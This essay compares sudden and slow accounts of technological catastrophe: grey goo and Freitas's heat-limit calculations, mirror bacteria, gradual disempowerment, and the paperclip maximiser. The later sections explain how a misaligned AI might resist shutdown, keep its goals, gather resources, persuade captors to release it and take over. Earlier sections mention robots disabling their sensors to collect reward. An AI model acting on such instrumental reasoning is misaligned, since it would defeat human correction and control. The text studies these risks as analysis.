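# Grey goo, paperclip maximisers and gradual loss of control: sudden and slow accounts of technological catastrophe

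## What the two kinds of scenario claim

Warnings that technology could ruin humanity's future mostly take one of two forms. Some describe a sudden disaster, in which a single runaway device destroys everything before people can respond. Others describe people gradually losing influence over their own societies through everyday products and business competition. Both are older than modern AI, though most versions of each now involve it.

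The best-known sudden scenario is the paperclip maximiser, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in 2003. A company gives a very capable AI system the single task of making as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that more machinery would mean more paperclips, and that people who might switch it off stand in the way of production. It stops them, and eventually takes the world apart for material, including the people. Nobody intended this, and the system acts without malice. Grey goo is an older scenario, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler described in 1986. In it, replicators, machines that copy themselves using the materials around them, consume the living world.

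The slow scenario might begin with a hospital buying software because it reads scans better than the doctors do. A bank lets a program approve loans because the program makes fewer mistakes. Tax offices, employers and armies make similar changes for sensible reasons, and those that hold back fall behind. After some decades, though no one can point to the day it happened, most people have little say in how things run because institutions no longer need their work or consent. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them.

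### The main terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts risks by scope (how many people, over how many generations) and by severity, and reserves the word "existential" for harms that crush nearly all future generations. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* separates endurable harms, which people recover from or learn to cope with, from terminal ones. It counts a lifetime prison sentence as terminal even though the prisoner is alive, which illustrates how a catastrophe could be existential without causing extinction. The exact definition remains unsettled, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) asks, among other things, whether to base it on lost potential or lost expected value.

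The paperclip machine is an optimiser, a system that searches for the actions that score highest on some measure. A route planner is a harmless optimiser that compares roads and picks the quickest. Problems arise when the measure is a proxy goal, a measurable target that stands in for what people want but may not match it. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner gives the example of American college entrance tests. Computers could score only pencil marks on an answer sheet, so the tests did not measure writing, and an official of the testing organisation reported that teachers feared schools would stop requiring students to write.

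An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not want. For example, a robot cleaner would be misaligned if it covered its dirt sensor and so registered a clean floor. The essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* mentions stories of robots that similarly learned to disable their sensors to collect the reward for a finished job.

The slow scenario does not require misalignment. Its harm is structural, meaning it comes from how incentives and institutions fit together and need not involve intent or malfunction. In a traffic jam, for example, every car works and every driver just wants to get home. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that analysts who look only for misuse and accidents will miss such harms. They point to 1914, when Europe's interlocking railway schedules forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing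 decisions about mobilisation. On one prominent but debated reading, this helped cause and widen the First World War, although the railways worked as their builders intended.

The traffic jam also involves an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who make the decision. Each driver who joins the jam delays everyone else, and has no reason to consider that delay when setting out.

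*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the sudden form decisive risk and the slow form accumulative risk. In the decisive form, a single sudden event causes the catastrophe, such as a takeover by an AI system. In the accumulative form, many smaller harms build up and reinforce each other until they cause one. Similarly, a bridge can collapse because a ship rams it, or it can collapse under an ordinary lorry because thirty years of rust and skipped inspections have weakened it.

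### How the stories differ

| | Sudden (decisive) | Slow (accumulative) |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts | One AI system, or one self-copying machine and its descendants | Many companies, governments and buyers, using machines that mostly work as sold |
| How fast | Too fast for people to respond | Over years or generations |
| Does anyone intend harm? | Usually not; someone set a harmless goal badly | Some may, but the story does not need them |
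| How visible is it? | Possibly hidden at first, then unmistakable | Each step is in plain view; the total is hard to see and easy to dispute |
| Can people undo it? | No, by assumption | Single steps, often; the whole, less and less |

Some proposals do not fit neatly into either kind. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, damage builds until a trigger causes a sudden collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment requires no collapse. Loss of control over a single AI system might also develop slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* rates gradual emergence as more likely than an instantaneous break. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". By that definition, a slow scenario is not a catastrophe, however badly it ends, but the definition has no bearing on whether the scenario could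 happen.

The row on who acts shows a deeper difference. A sudden scenario has a culprit, even if the culprit is a machine. The slow scenario better fits a proposal by Winner, recounted in the essay *Reframing Technocracy*, to replace the question "Who governs?" with "What governs?" He meant the requirements that a technological society imposes on whoever holds office.

### Older roots: Wiener and Winner

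Both stories have precedents in older tales. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a novice enchants a broom to do his chores but cannot make it stop. When he chops it in half, both halves carry on working. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took this and similar tales as a serious model of automation in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He observed that in these tales magic carries out orders literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", for example, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son.

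Wiener's examples were industrial and military. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from war games may choose one that wins on points but destroys the country, if the rules of the games do not match what the country wants. He warned that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt should first check that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they actually want.

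Wiener worried about machines' speed as well as bad instructions. Draughts programs of the day could outplay their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and he expected people to understand what such machines were doing only after the machines had done it, when criticism would be too late to change anything. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to an operator who does not know when to press it.

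Wiener also applied the same reasoning to processes slower than a human life, though this is less often noticed. He held that trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. An individual scientist, for example, sees only a small part of the development of science, so he can barely judge whether it serves the ends he cares about. This argument is close to the slow story, and Wiener made it seventeen years before Winner's book.

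Winner uses "autonomous technology" as a label for every view on which technology has escaped human control. He calls the idea "patently bizarre" on its surface and asks why so many careful people have held it. He doubts that those in charge of technology still control it in the way people suppose, though he does not think that machines have a will or that nobody is in charge.

His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the district for fishing trips, and the herders soon adopted it because they could use it to do the yearly roundup in a single operation. They no longer spent the winter close to their animals, and tame reindeer went wild. Fertility fell, possibly because the machines stampeded pregnant females. Fuel and repairs cost cash, so many families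 sold their reindeer and gave up herding. A highly egalitarian society very quickly became hierarchical. The herders had adopted the snowmobile knowingly and for good reasons, but they had not chosen these effects.

Winner calls this pattern technological drift, and he argues that it is hard to reverse because of what he calls reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. The wish to get about, for example, becomes a need for a car. Cars need roads, fuel and traffic control, and according to a summary of his argument in The Society Pages, people commit themselves to such networks gradually, without realising how hard it will be to back out.

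Winner himself reports an old objection to this view. Seymour Melman, a critic of the arms industry, thought that talk of runaway technology excuses decision-makers: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." The Skolt case supports Winner, since no particular person or group was responsible. Melman's point is stronger where a few identifiable companies or ministries choose what to build, as they do with the most advanced AI.

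### Following from incentives

A development incentive is a gain in money, power or security that leads people to build or adopt a technology in a certain form. A scenario follows from such incentives if, at every step, somebody gains by taking that step, given what everyone else is doing. Such a scenario does not require a madman or an extraordinary blunder. Few scenarios meet this standard at every step. Companies have obvious reasons to build capable optimisers, but no one gains from a world made of paperclips, so the paperclip story also needs a technical claim about how a profitable system comes to pursue a ruinous goal. Most steps in the slow story follow directly from incentives, but its later stages need an explanation of why people who are losing out do not use votes, laws or their own purchases to stop the process.

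Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a simple malfunction. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting their unit at the time.

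Four questions bring out how far a given scenario rests on incentives:

1. Who gains from building the dangerous thing?
2. Who bears the harm?
3. What would reveal the harm in time?
4. What happens to an actor who abstains?

Wiener's bottle factory is a fairly mild case. The owner who stands to gain also bears the loss. Unsold stock reveals the error, though late, and a rival can keep a human manager in charge without suffering for it. A mistake like this can ruin a firm, but it has no obvious way to spread. The snowmobile is a much worse case. Herders with cash and mechanical skill gained, while much of the loss fell on their neighbours. The damage to the herds showed only once the machines were in use. A herder who stayed on skis could not have carried on as before, because the reindeer had gone wild and only an organised fleet of snowmobiles could corral them.

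Extinction would kill the builder too, which should make builders somewhat more careful. But a builder who takes the risk keeps most of the gains and bears only a tiny share of the loss, and the rest of humanity never agreed to take that risk. The builder may also think the danger is small.

Winner points out that democratic politics relies on people noticing threats to their interests in time to organise a defence. With fast-moving technology they often notice too late, and he calls the result "barndoor closure", after the door that people shut once the horses have gone.

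Many remedies ask someone to hold back, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many competitive situations a change in one actor's behaviour would leave the risk roughly the same. They quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought his country would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". If each side reasons this way, restraint lasts only until one side suspects that the other has abandoned it.

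### Bad, permanent, or beyond human control

People arguing about these scenarios often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that a harm is bad, that it is permanent, and that it ends humanity's control over its own affairs.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophic disasters from existential ones. Catastrophic disasters are enormous, with a rough threshold of a tenth of the world's population, but humanity can recover from them, as Europe did after the Black Death killed a third of its people. Existential disasters are those from which humanity could never regain its full potential. By this definition, a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe, even though people would still be in charge.

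Loss of control is the least settled of the three ideas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the term both to AI systems that actively undermine control and to people who passively give it up, so it can cover both sudden and slow accounts. In the passive case, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), people hand over important decisions because of competitive pressure or because they trust the machine's judgement.

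Experts disagree on whether a loss of control must be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared existing definitions and found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves recovery open, while several others assume that there is no clear way back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses two wordings. The first is "no clear path to regaining control". The second, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, covers cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A government that mistook an extremely costly recovery for an impossible one might give up too soon.

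People also disagree about whether losing control is bad in itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) records the view that it is a harm alongside lost money and lost lives. Someone who cares only about how well people live would need to know how the machines treat people before calling the loss of control bad.

The paperclip story includes all three claims, since an extinct species has lost everything for good. In the slow story, each claim needs its own evidence. Proof that an app wastes people's evenings, or that automation has lowered their wages, would show that something bad is happening, but not that people could not reverse it or that the decision was no longer theirs.

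## Grey goo: runaway replicators and the case against them

Grey goo began as a warning about an untried way of making things. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed the molecular assembler, a computer-controlled arm much smaller than a living cell. Chemists usually mix ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. An assembler would instead hold molecules in chosen positions and, according to the survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, use physical force to supply any energy the reaction needed. Drexler expected assemblers to build a great deal, though not everything that could exist.

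One assembler would be too slow to be useful on its own. The arm that Drexler later designed would make about a million placements a second. If each placement added one atom, it would need more than a trillion years to build a kilogram of carbon. Drexler's early solution, taken from biology, was to have assemblers copy themselves. He described a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals and making one copy in 1,000 seconds. The two then make two more, and so on. After ten hours there are 68 billion. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, but the chemicals would run out long before then.

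A replicator in a bottle of chemicals stops multiplying when its food runs out. Drexler feared one that could feed on the living world. He wrote that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The name "grey goo" was a comment on their worth, not their colour or texture, since a replicator might outcompete every living thing and still be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass.

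The warning took up two paragraphs and a note in the book. It reached a far wider public in 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* magazine. The Register (2000) reported that Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication arising from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he thought more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction. In a news report that IATP, an American agricultural policy institute, reposted, Joy warned of accidents and abuses "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". The essay therefore raised two dangers, accidental escape from a laboratory and deliberate release. The arguments against grey goo are much stronger against the first danger than the second.

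### Two hours to eat the biosphere

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, soon put numbers to the fear. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, began with the simplest possible case, in which nothing gets in the replicators' way:

M = M₀ × exp(t/T)

Here M₀ is the mass of the first replicator, M is the total mass after t seconds, and T is the time a replicator needs to build its own mass. The formula assumes that each new part starts work as soon as it exists, so the population doubles every 0.69 × T seconds.

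Freitas estimated that the smallest replicator able to live off biological matter would need about 70 million atoms, which weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. At a million placements a second, it could copy itself in roughly 100 seconds. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, of which 23% is carbon. Machines made mostly of diamond-like carbon could therefore reach about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg before they ran out of material. Solving for time gives:

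t = T × ln(M/M₀) = 100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds

That is a little over two hours, or about 109 doublings of 69 seconds each. If every copy had to be complete before it started work, the total would be about three hours. Most of the growth comes at the end. In the two-hour case, the goo would weigh only a kilogram after 68 minutes, more than halfway through.

A replication time of 100 seconds is much shorter than that of the quickest bacteria, which need 15 to 20 minutes and can digest only a few kinds of food. Freitas treated 100 seconds as a minimum, and most of his paper is about what would stop real replicators from growing at that rate.

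### Wind, sulphur and heat

The distance replicators must travel limits how fast they can spread. Tiny machines without powerful engines would move at about the speed of the wind, roughly 10 metres a second, and would need about 30 days to cover the globe from a single starting point. They would need three days from 100 evenly spaced starting points and about 40 minutes from a million. Freitas concluded that distance alone does not rule out a very fast catastrophe. It does rule one out for most accidents, though, because an accident normally starts in one place and only someone who wanted the result would arrange a million releases.

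Scarce elements are a weaker limit. The designs of the time were 4% to 8% sulphur by weight, while the human body is only about 0.2% sulphur. Gathering enough sulphur might therefore make each copy take up to 41 times as long. But that would lengthen a two-hour copying time to only three and a half days, and a better design might use less sulphur.

Freitas put most weight on heat. Drexler had estimated that building carbon-rich products would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram, unless the designers made saving energy a priority. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by growing warmer and radiating more into space. Freitas used this to find the shortest possible time for the last doubling, when the replicators are most numerous:

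t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ × θ⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

E is the heat released, in joules, and θ is the Earth's average temperature in kelvin. The first term in the brackets is the power the Earth radiates, and the second is the power it absorbs from the Sun. For E, Freitas multiplied 100 megajoules per kilogram by the total mass of living things, which gives 5 × 10²³ joules. In this simple model, which ignores greenhouse gases, the Earth's normal temperature is about 281 K. With 4°C of warming it can radiate only about 10¹⁶ watts more, so the last doubling takes at least 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

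Freitas gives 20 months as the time for the whole process, although by his own reasoning the earlier doublings would add about as much again. The result depends heavily on how much warming the replicators can tolerate and how much energy they waste. His figures for the last doubling, converted from seconds, are:

| Average temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4°C of warming) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
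| 300 K (19°C of warming) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

The values in the right-hand column are close to a theoretical minimum, and Freitas knew of no design that could achieve them. He expected early replicators to fall in the left-hand column, because a machine that can digest every kind of living matter would be too complicated to be efficient.

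Even the left-hand column probably overstates the delay. Freitas estimated that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat he assumed for the last doubling. Replicators powered by the biomass they consumed could not release more than that, and the formula already includes sunlight. Either the last doubling would take about four months instead of 20, or the replicators would run short of energy and leave part of the biosphere unconverted, which Freitas thought possible.

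Freitas concluded that satellites would detect the heat from fast-growing goo, and that if goo grew slowly enough to escape them, people would have years to find it by other means. Very slow goo might not outpace regrowth, since it would have to remove somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year to do so. He therefore recommended constant infrared monitoring from space, research into defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and reproduce.

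In one less comforting scenario of his, solar-powered airborne replicators could go from blocking 1% of sunlight to blocking all of it in about three and a half hours. He hoped that sensitive dust monitors would find them earlier.

### Noticing is not stopping

The paper drew objections within weeks. The programmer Hal Finney praised it for bringing numbers to a vague debate, but thought its reassurance was unfounded. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, pointed out that the 20 months apply only to goo that grows slowly enough to avoid notice, and that people would notice even that growth. He preferred another of Freitas's cases, in which the goo grows at full speed until the Earth reaches 300 K. At that point the goo makes up only 0.001% of living matter, and the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months.

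Finney also doubted the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had meant it for systems whose designers did not care much about saving energy, whereas designers of stealthy goo would care a great deal. Plants use only 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. At 10 megajoules, the time would fall from seven months to about three weeks.

Peter McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, found a different gap in Freitas's argument. Freitas had calculated the heat from turning living things into replicators, but goo could kill them without converting them. McCluskey imagined replicators that convert a tenth of what they destroy and store the rest for later. Destruction could then spread about ten times faster than the heat limit suggests.

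The effects of the two corrections multiply, because Finney's lowers the heat per kilogram built and McCluskey's lowers the number of kilograms. Together they would cut seven months to about two days. Heat would then no longer be the main constraint on an accident, because goo that escaped from one laboratory would still need about a month to blow around the world.

Both critics also objected that Freitas treated detection as the hard part. McCluskey pointed out that people can spot AIDS, wildfires and military invasions early and still fail to contain them. Freitas thought defenders would win because they could stockpile machines in advance, their machines would not need to reproduce, and wrecking a complicated device is generally easier than building one. But one defence he sketched uses 10²¹ tiny robots to inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney thought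 that goo could have "wiped out the world ten times over" before anyone built such a system.

This last objection is hard to answer because Freitas's heat limit assumes crude, wasteful replicators, but his defence requires some of the most advanced nanotechnology anyone has imagined. His calculations do not show that anyone could stop early replicators within a month, even if they make it unlikely that such replicators could destroy the biosphere in an afternoon.

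### Why a manufacturer would not build one

Freitas also argued, without relying on any assumptions about defence, that a replicator able to eat the biosphere was "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because building one would take a long and deliberate engineering effort. Four years later, in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, asked who would have a reason to make that effort. The paper's abstract appears in *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded.

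Their argument starts from the premise that a manufacturer wants products. The efficient way to make products with molecular machines is to arrange the machines in a factory, where each does one job and passes its work to the next. Drexler had already outlined such a factory in 1992. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes it, small organic molecules enter in solution, and machines sort and orient them. Ten stages of progressively larger machines then assemble the pieces, producing about a kilogram of goods an hour.

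A machine in such a factory needs almost none of the abilities that would make a replicator dangerous. It stays in one place and receives pure feedstock, so it doesn't need to travel or digest leaves or soil. Its instructions come from outside, so it carries no blueprint that it could copy, with errors, into a next generation. The Foresight Institute wrote that a machine taken out of the factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". Leaving these abilities out also makes the machine cheaper and simpler.

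The factories could still multiply. One could make the parts for a second, and the two could make the parts for two more, which is the "exponential" in the paper's title. Drexler had wanted self-copying assemblers in 1986 because they would provide this rapid growth. But the factories' growth would stop as soon as people stopped supplying feedstock or instructions.

To get from the factory to grey goo, someone would have to put back everything the factory left out and make it all work outdoors. That would be very difficult, and no customer would pay for it. The answers to the previous section's four questions about incentives are therefore unusually reassuring for grey goo, because nobody profits from building the dangerous version and a company that abstains loses nothing to its competitors. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that banning anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine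 was possible and desirable.

They accepted that people could use advanced nanotechnology to build such a machine, "with great difficulty and little incentive", but thought other dangers were greater. They argued that weapons that do not replicate would be easier to make and more likely to attract funding, so they wanted discussion of dangerous systems to focus on military competition and arms control.

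The argument is strong against accidents, because a company is unlikely to accidentally build a complicated machine that it has no use for. It is weaker against the small groups that worried Joy, because people who want to cause destruction do not need a commercial reason to build a replicator, and the spread of molecular factories might give them better tools. They would still have to do most of the hardest engineering without help from industry.

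The argument about factories does not depend on Drexler's motives. He did want people to stop discussing grey goo, and in 2000 Finney suspected that the Foresight Institute had made a political decision to play it down.

### Drexler's complaint

Drexler thought the grey goo scare had done damage. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had described a worst case in 1986 because he feared that people would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology that they would ignore the risks. He had not expected swarms of "nanobugs" to become the popular image of the field. He said that scientists in loosely related areas also called "nanotechnology" then tried to distance themselves from goo by wrongly denying his original ideas. In his view, all this made it harder to discuss research priorities and strategic competition between countries. Researchers on molecular manufacturing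 had started to abandon small self-replicating systems more than ten years earlier.

When asked what he would do differently, Drexler said he would still have described the risks, but would have used "a less appealingly alliterative term", and suggested "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also have talked about desktop factories sooner, so that people would picture a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a printer.

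Drexler had a stake in this, and his article is mostly testimony, but goo did get a lot of attention. In Britain the Prince of Wales, now King Charles III, called on the Royal Society to investigate the risks of nanotechnology, and much of the media commentary that followed was about goo. In its July 2004 report, the Society judged self-replicating machines too far off to concern regulators.

By then Drexler had moved partly from a sudden account of catastrophe towards a slow one. He thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies "in a world dominated by economic and strategic competition". He later made a comparable proposal to build AI as many limited services instead of one all-purpose agent.

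### Could anyone build an assembler at all?

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought the whole debate was mistaken because assemblers were impossible. He and Drexler argued the point in print between 2001 and 2003. Smalley's first objection was that the arms would be too fat, because controlling a reaction means controlling many atoms at once and there is no room for that many "fingers". His second was that the fingers would be sticky, so an atom would often cling to the arm instead of going where it should. Drexler replied that ribosomes, the parts of living cells that build proteins, put molecules together precisely without either problem. Smalley accepted this, but said that such chemistry depends on water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would work mechanically and not need water. Neither persuaded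 the other, and the exchange ended in bad temper.

If Smalley was right, Drexler's grey goo is impossible, and so are most of the factories that were meant to replace it. Experiments have not settled this. Grey goo is still hypothetical in 2026, and the work closest to molecular manufacturing looks little like Drexler's plans. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, found that the field is in its early stages, with uses mostly confined to a few specialities. Researchers can arrange atoms on silicon surfaces to make tiny electronic parts. They can also design strands of DNA that fold themselves into boxes, gears and rotors, and make a trillion copies in one batch. Scaling up is a major obstacle because the number of things that can go wrong rises steeply as objects get bigger.

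The DNA work supports part of Phoenix and Drexler's argument. The copies come from ordinary laboratory chemistry, and nobody has needed a free-living machine to make them in large numbers.

### Mirror bacteria

Biologists, however, now worry about a self-replicating hazard that needs no nanomachines. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms. No one has made one, and mirror biology is still in its infancy according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, an article on 38 scientists' warning about the danger to living things. The worry is that immune defences might fail against such an organism, which could then also threaten ecosystems. *The Economist* called for limits on the research for these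 reasons in October 2026, according to Life.ru's *В «зеркальной жизни» увидели риск появления существ, способных убить всё живое* (2026).

The reassuring arguments about grey goo do not apply well to microbes. Phoenix and Drexler's factories are safe because they cannot spread, feed themselves or carry their own instructions, but ordinary bacteria do all three. Freitas's heat limit would not help much either, since a microbe can do enormous harm by infecting living things without converting them all into copies of itself.

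The incentives are also less clear-cut. There is no obvious market for a mirror bacterium, and the synthetic biologist John Glass has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making one is a very bad idea. But mirror-image molecules might lead to better medicines (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*), so scientists have good reasons to work on related chemistry. Any rule would have to separate the useful molecules from the dangerous organism. Some scientists want to ban research towards mirror organisms outright, while others would accept heavy restrictions, according to Cara (2026) in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*.

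Nield (2026) reported in November, in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, that there may be a way to detect mirror life if it appears. Finney and McCluskey's objection applies here too, because people would still need a way to stop it.

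## The paperclip maximiser: catastrophe from a misdirected goal

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a machine that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. The best reason to doubt that anyone will build grey goo is that nobody would pay for a machine that consumes the biosphere. That reason doesn't apply to machines that pursue goals skilfully, which many people would pay for.

The paperclip maximiser dates from 2003. In March of that year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote to the Extropians, a mailing list about future technology, and mentioned in passing a hostile AI devoted to making endless paperclips. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki on AI safety, credits him with the first mention. Bostrom presented a paper with the same example about five months later.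 He may have written the paper before Yudkowsky's message, so it is unclear who thought of the example first.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom used paperclips to show that a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be "something completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Such a machine might come about if a well-meaning team of programmers made "a big mistake in designing its goal system". It would then turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Later retellings added the company that orders the paperclips.

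Bostrom still recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought it could protect people from advanced nanotechnology in the hands of armies or terrorists, whereas if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive the dangers of both.

### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

Most people take the story to be about a machine that carries out a badly chosen instruction from its makers. Researchers call this an outer alignment failure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a version with a nobler goal, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

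Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an inner alignment failure, in which people aim for a sensible goal but training leaves the system with a different one. Researchers have seen this on a small scale in a game-playing program that they trained to open chests with keys. The program also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. In Yudkowsky's version, the accidental goal could be as pointless as filling space with molecular squiggles, which is why the Alignment Forum renamed its entry on the paperclip maximiser.

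An inner failure could produce a paperclip maximiser even if nobody had asked for paperclips, so the objection that nobody would give a powerful machine that order applies only to an outer failure. The remedies differ too. Bostrom suggested that people could enlist a superintelligence to work out what they really meant by a request. That might prevent a badly worded order from causing a disaster, but only if the machine already has the goal of helping them.

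### What the argument assumes

The argument has four main premises. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a machine of any intelligence could have almost any goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the examples of dancing the Macarena and reshaping the Earth into a tetrahedron. People sometimes object that a very intelligent machine would see that paperclips are pointless, but that judgement depends on human standards, which the machine may not share.

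The thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could equally well have serving humanity as its highest goal, with no wish to rebel. Gallow adds that a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper on the thesis, uses an informal test for having a goal, which an agent passes if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. By this test, an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has making ice cream among its goals.

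Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate aims. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom gave the best-known statement in 2012. He listed five such aims: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would have reason to acquire more computers, because it could then calculate more digits. It would also have reason to get rid of people, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain material it could use.

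The machine must also be capable enough to get its way. In 2003 Bostrom thought that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, and that the first superintelligence might have no rival. Even if its makers confined it to a computer with only a text connection to the world, it might persuade them to release it. The Alignment Forum's entry describes a machine that keeps improving its own intelligence, but adds that a much less impressive one might take over a heavily automated society with a narrow trick. One commenter on *The problem*, an online statement of MIRI's case, thought that a slower transition, with three years of work with near-human AI before superintelligence, would make it much harder to say whether a takeover was likely.

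Finally, the catastrophe requires that nobody can correct the mistake later. Bostrom argued that a machine judges every option by its current goal, including the option of changing that goal. A machine built to make paperclips would predict that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep the goal. Bostrom meant this to be reassuring, because a machine that starts out friendly would stay friendly, and he thought this a good reason to give a superintelligence one clear top goal. But by the same reasoning, a machine that starts out with a bad goal would keep it.

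*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal is not failing to pursue anything it still wants. This is a fair point about irrationality, but it may not make much practical difference, because an agent that plans ahead decides whether to drop a goal while it still has that goal. Gallow considers an agent that can either keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. The possible results are keeping its desires and getting A, keeping them and getting B, and changing them and getting A. If each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, there is a two in three chance that it does best by keeping its desires.

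### When a higher score makes things worse

A small calculation shows how a reasonable proxy goal can turn harmful. Suppose a hospital has 100 units of effort to divide between x, the number of patients it sees, and y, the care it takes with each. It measures x but not y. The true value of its work is:

V = √x + √y, where x + y = 100

The square roots mean that each extra unit of either good adds less than the one before. The hospital starts with x at 20. An optimiser whose goal includes only x will raise x as high as it can. The last column assumes instead that each good is worthless without the other, so the true value is √(x × y). The two value columns use different scales, so only the changes within each column matter.

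| Measured good (x) | Unmeasured good (y) | True value, √x + √y | True value if both are essential, √(x × y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 40 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |

Raising x from 20 to 50 improves the true value, and anyone who checked the results then would conclude that the measure worked. Raising it to 100 cuts the true value to 10, below where it started. Nearly two-thirds of the loss occurs as x goes from 90 to 100. A weak optimiser that never got past 60 or 70 would do almost no harm, so good results from weak optimisers are poor evidence of how strong ones will perform.

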